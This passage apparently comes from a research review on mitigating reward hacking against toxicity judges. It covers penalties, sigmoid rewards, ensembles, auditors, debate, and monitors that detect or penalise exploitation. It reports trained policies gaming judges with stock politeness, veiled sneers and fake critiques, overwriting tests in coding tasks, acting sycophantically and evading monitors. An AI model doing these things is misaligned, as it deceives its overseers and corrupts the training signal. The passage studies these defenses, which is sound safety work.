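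A penalty that prevents a collapse can still let the model avoid words needlessly. In the wedding-speech example, the judge gave drafts a toxicity score of 0.30 if they called the couple gay and 0.05 if they did not. Suppose half of the starting model's drafts use the word "gay". At the exact optimum of the training objective, about 8% of drafts still use it with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 30% with a weight of 0.3. The drop to 8% raises the reward by about 0.11, while the penalty subtracts only 0.04.

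Other measures of distance from the starting model may work better. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents a penalty with a proof about raising the true reward, and reports that it outperformed the usual penalties.

Well-timed early stopping worked as well as any other safeguard in Fu's experiments. The table shows the policy's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

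| Reward | After one pass through the training prompts | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| From five merged reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid (explained below) | 70.8% | 69.4% |

With the unchanged reward, training ruined the policy, yet its best checkpoint was as good as the others. (The sigmoid run did slightly worse at its "best" checkpoint than at the end, because the researchers chose checkpoints on different prompts. Differences of a point or two probably mean little.)

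Here, DeepSeek-V3 both chose the best checkpoints and graded them. In toxicity training, a second judge that measures only toxicity could easily choose a checkpoint from too late in the run, as the harmfulness score would have done with Kundu and colleagues' evasive policy. A usefulness score and a count of how often the policy mentions particular groups would both help.

Fu and colleagues' own method makes the timing less critical. Several of their runs went wrong once the average reward passed about 6.0, a threshold that presumably depends on the reward model. Very high rewards also made it harder for PPO's value model to learn. They therefore compared each reply with a reference reply to the same prompt and used the reward

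r′ = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the policy's reply and the reference reply. The new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's reply is better than the reference. A reply that scores the same as the reference gets 0.50, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Going from 3 points above the reference to 6 adds less than 0.05, so the policy gains little from raising its score into the range where scores become unreliable. The researchers normally averaged over ten reference replies, but one worked about as well.

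The sigmoid policy kept its high win rate through a second pass over the prompts, while the merged and rescaled rewards failed. But its win rate did not peak any higher, and Fu and colleagues expect any policy to start hacking if trained long enough.

Toxicity training would probably benefit less from the sigmoid. A reward of one minus the Perspective score already lies between 0 and 1. A guard model's verdict has only two values, and GRPO computes the same advantages whatever numbers represent pass and fail, so the sigmoid would change nothing. It could help when the reward is a classifier's raw output, which has no upper limit, or includes a helpfulness score. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking in their GRPO runs even without the sigmoid, but GRPO policies exploited their judges in both Lyu's and Liu's experiments, so using GRPO does not reliably prevent hacking.

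Kim and colleagues' rule gives the full reward to any answer with harm scores below 0.1, so lowering the scores further earns nothing more. This removes the incentive for needless avoidance if the judge's bias stays below that threshold. A threshold just above 0.3 would also protect the wedding speech, but it would give some mild insults the full reward.

### Several judges at once

An ensemble scores each reply with several judges and uses the average or strictest score as the reward. Two early papers on this method, both from 2023, summarize their conclusions in their titles: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues.

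Averaging helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

times that of a single judge. Five judges with unrelated errors reduce it to 20%. If the correlation is 0.6, five judges only reduce it to 68%, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%.

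Reward models that differ only in their training settings tend to have highly correlated errors. The five merged reward models in Fu's comparison shared training data but had different learning rates and random seeds. Merging averages the models' weights rather than their scores, but has a similar aim. Merging them delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Five toxicity classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments would probably share many errors. Perspective and ToxiGen HateBERT would make a better pair, because they failed on different texts in Villate-Castillo's tests. Using the strictest judge's score for each reply reduces misses but adds false alarms. If five judges each flag 2% of harmless replies, and their false alarms are unrelated, together they flag almost 10%. A model trained on these scores could learn to avoid more harmless content.

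An ensemble can prevent empty politeness only if at least one member measures usefulness, as in the Qwen team's hybrid reward.

### A judge that locates the violation

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, gave the judge a more detailed task. They trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to retract harmful text partway through a reply. The policy writes a marker for the type of violation and a command to delete the last X tokens, then continues. Software removes the deleted passage from what the user sees. The judge, a prompted language model, identifies any violation and where it occurs, and these rules turn its findings into a reward:

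| What the policy does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a reply without violations or retractions | +1 |
| Retracts a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracts a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Retracts harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

Toxicity was one of ten categories, alongside subjects such as health, finance and illicit drugs.

The researchers checked the judge on 100 pairs of prompts and replies they had constructed by hand. It was right 97.6% to 98.0% of the time, depending on how they worded its instructions. With only 100 pairs, its true accuracy on similar text could plausibly be as low as 93%. They describe the violations as high severity in 43 pairs, medium in 38 and low in 19. These add up to 100, so every pair seems to have contained a violation. If so, the check could not measure how often the judge wrongly flags clean replies.

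They then repeated the training with a weaker judge, Llama 3 8B, which was right on only 82% of the same pairs. Harmful requests succeeded against the resulting policies 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 1% to 2% for policies trained with the stronger judge. The rate was 14% to 17% for models that had learned to retract text from examples, without reinforcement learning.

So the judge's accuracy mattered surprisingly little, possibly because the weaker judge's mistakes followed no pattern that the policy could easily produce. Lyu's experiments with mathematics judges also showed that accuracy on ordinary text poorly predicts how easily a policy can exploit a judge. But the paper's main text doesn't specify what decided whether a request had succeeded. If a similar language model made that decision, it may have accepted the same harmful replies as the training judge.

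When attackers inserted harmful material into the middle of a reply, the three smallest models prevented 96% of the attacks in the "toxic" category. Much of this protection depends on the policy retracting harmful text, which it still starts to write fairly often. When the researchers blocked the retraction commands in one model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

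The judge checks usefulness only after a retraction, so under these rules an empty but polite response, such as a bland refusal, earns +1 immediately. A sneer that the judge misses also earns +1. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed the same, but this doesn't rule out empty politeness, because the Qwen policy that refused nearly everything also did well on such tests.

### Searching for exploits before training

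Another way to improve a judge is to attack it first. Zhao and colleagues did this by hand when they added empty openers to their judge's training data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automated the attack in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They used PPO to train a language model, the "hacker", to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Alongside it, they trained an "auditor", a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a reply is genuinely good. The hacker earned extra reward for fooling the auditor, and the researchers kept training the auditor on the hacker's latest replies and on older ones that had fooled it.

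The auditor's good examples were replies that people had preferred. Choosing bad examples was harder, because some of the hacker's high-scoring replies might really be good. The researchers favored those that scored well above the human-preferred reply and whose activations departed from the rejected reply's in a different direction than the preferred reply's did.

When the real policy is trained, the program multiplies the reward model's score R by a power of the auditor's estimate A:

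R′ = R · A^γ

In a test on high-scoring replies, A averaged 0.89 for genuine replies and 0.21 for exploits. If both kinds have a score of 0.90 and γ is 2, a reply with the first estimate keeps a reward of 0.71 and a reply with the second keeps 0.04. (This requires positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating in programming tasks, but not on toxicity. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy figure is how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Cheating includes writing the expected outputs into the program instead of solving the problem.

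| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Standard PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| With ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| With retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| With auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble reduced both kinds of hacking but also removed much of the gain in helpfulness. Instead of using an auditor, the researchers retrained the reward model with the hacker's replies added to its training data. This worked better than the penalty or the ensemble, but not as well as the auditor.

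Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining being a one-time repair, which the policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor acts throughout training. But the auditor's weights are also fixed while the real policy trains, so it is a one-time repair too. It may have done better because it had already been exposed to many rounds of attempts to evade it, or because it could use information in the activations that the reward model's single score leaves out.

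A hacker trained against a toxicity judge might well find that veiled sneers and stock phrases score well, but someone would still have to establish which replies were actually civil. Beigi and colleagues checked their good examples against task-specific measures, and for toxicity that would mean careful human labels. They acknowledge that the auditor may miss problems that come from the preference data. If annotators preferred speeches that left out the couple's sexuality, the auditor would learn to classify the omission as good. The method also needs access to the judge's activations, which a web service like Perspective doesn't provide.

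An auditor for toxicity would probably need to be trained on examples of toxicity exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from cheating in code.

### A judge with an opponent to help it

A judge may overlook a flaw that it would recognize if another model pointed it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model is the judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. Training on each mathematics problem went as follows.

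1. The policy writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as an opponent and writes a short critique of the solution.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solution's reward is the share of favorable verdicts, and the critique's reward is one minus that share. If six of the eight verdicts are favorable, the solution gets 0.75 and the critique 0.25.
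5. The update adjusts the policy in both roles.

In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy with a program that checked each final answer against the correct one. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the checking program. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the checking program (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

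The two-point gain is modest and matters less than what happened after the peak. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had started to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the correct answers about as well as before. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions.

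Debate gives the policy a second way to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the opponent won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When the judge could not reason before answering, the opponent often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to believe them. Letting the policy write a rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also cite similar work by Wells and colleagues in which spurious critiques did exploit the judge.

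Mathematics suits this experiment because every problem has a correct answer, which the researchers could hide from the debate and use to measure accuracy. For toxicity, the closest substitute for correct answers is human ratings, but the raters in Welbl's study often disagreed. Without correct answers, nobody can train the comparison policy that defines the gap, so toxicity has no direct equivalent of a figure like 45%.

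Debate could still help with missed toxicity. In the short story example, an opponent could explain that calling the user brave for showing the story implies it is embarrassing. But the opponent earns reward whenever the judge rejects a reply, even a harmless one. It could claim to find an insult in almost anything, and the judge can't check that claim by redoing a calculation. In *Jagged Judges*, adaptive arguments from another model changed more than 60% of the verdicts on ToxiGen. If false accusations succeed, the policy will learn to avoid the subjects that attract them. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be harder to recognize in subjective areas.

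### Detecting exploitation during training

A developer who notices early that a policy has begun to exploit its judge can still stop training and repair the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to identify when this exploitation begins in rubric-based training, where a prompted judge scores each reply against a list of written criteria. They gave the judge a known flaw by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a reply had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. This let them track the score with and without the bonus.

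Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, with four features for each. The policy learned to exploit the bonus for the feature in six of the eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among high-scoring replies.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
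|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor replies during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good replies. On each task, the policy exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that such features spread along with the good replies that contain them, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus.

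Six runs are not many, but the pattern suggests that a short trial run could reveal empty politeness while giving false reassurance that the judge doesn't miss veiled sneers. A policy may overuse kind phrases early because they tend to occur in civil replies. It may take much longer to exploit a judge that misses veiled sneers, since civil replies don't tend to contain them.

The researchers also built an agent, a language model with analysis tools, to work out from the training logs when hacking began. It had access to the prompts, replies, criteria and scores, but not the score without the bonus. It compared early replies with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed and narrowed down when the change began. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained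 hacking, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

Comparing replies over time is especially useful for detecting empty politeness and needless avoidance. An agent could detect that the same comforting sentence now appears in half of all replies, or that the policy has stopped mentioning gay characters. It would have more trouble with sneers that its underlying language model doesn't recognize as insults. The agent only reports the problem, so a person still has to fix the reward.

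*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also uses its warnings to intervene during training. It reports that this raised the policy's win rate with human raters by 8.3 points and added about 2% to the cost of training.

### Monitors that change the reward

A monitor can also flag suspicious replies as the policy writes them. Training can then penalize the flagged replies or leave them out of the update. The main experiments on this used coding tasks. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Qwen3-4B could pass a programming problem by overwriting the tests meant to check its solution.

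An earlier benchmark in this coding environment compared penalties with screening. Without a monitor, the trained policy cheated on about 79% of problems. With a monitor that caught every case of cheating, penalties reduced this to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, the policy still learned to cheat in one of the three runs with penalties. Penalties generally reduced cheating more than screening did, but when the monitor was inaccurate, they also did more harm to the policy's ability to solve problems.

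To see why the two interventions behave differently, suppose a toxicity judge passes all eight replies in a group, four of them courteous and four veiled sneers. A monitor flags three of the sneers.

- With a penalty that sets their reward to 0, GRPO gives the three flagged sneers an advantage of −1.21 and the other five replies +0.72. Training suppresses the kind of sneer that the monitor recognizes, but it reinforces the kind that gets past it as strongly as courtesy.
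- With screening, only five replies remain, and all have the same reward. Training learns nothing from the group, so it neither suppresses the flagged sneers nor rewards the policy for evading the monitor.

The later coding experiments showed the same trade-off. Monitors that passed more information to the policy through the reward suppressed hacking better, but policies evaded them more often. Some policies learned to evade even highly accurate monitors, including both probes and prompted language models. Adding easier problems to the training set could reduce hacking, which fits Lyu's finding that policies exploited their judges only on hard problems. The equivalent in toxicity training would be to mix in prompts that rarely provoke abuse.

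The researchers then applied these lessons to medical chat, where the policy could gain reward through sycophancy, and to biography writing, where it could gain reward by making things up. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that some of the improved monitors brought hacking back to its level before training. This result is more encouraging for reducing toxicity because these tasks are closer to ordinary conversation than programming is.

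A toxicity monitor would help most with missed toxicity, but only if it caught insults that the judge overlooked. Its false alarms would add to needless avoidance, particularly if training penalizes flagged replies. Once its verdicts affect the reward, the monitor can't serve as an independent second judge.
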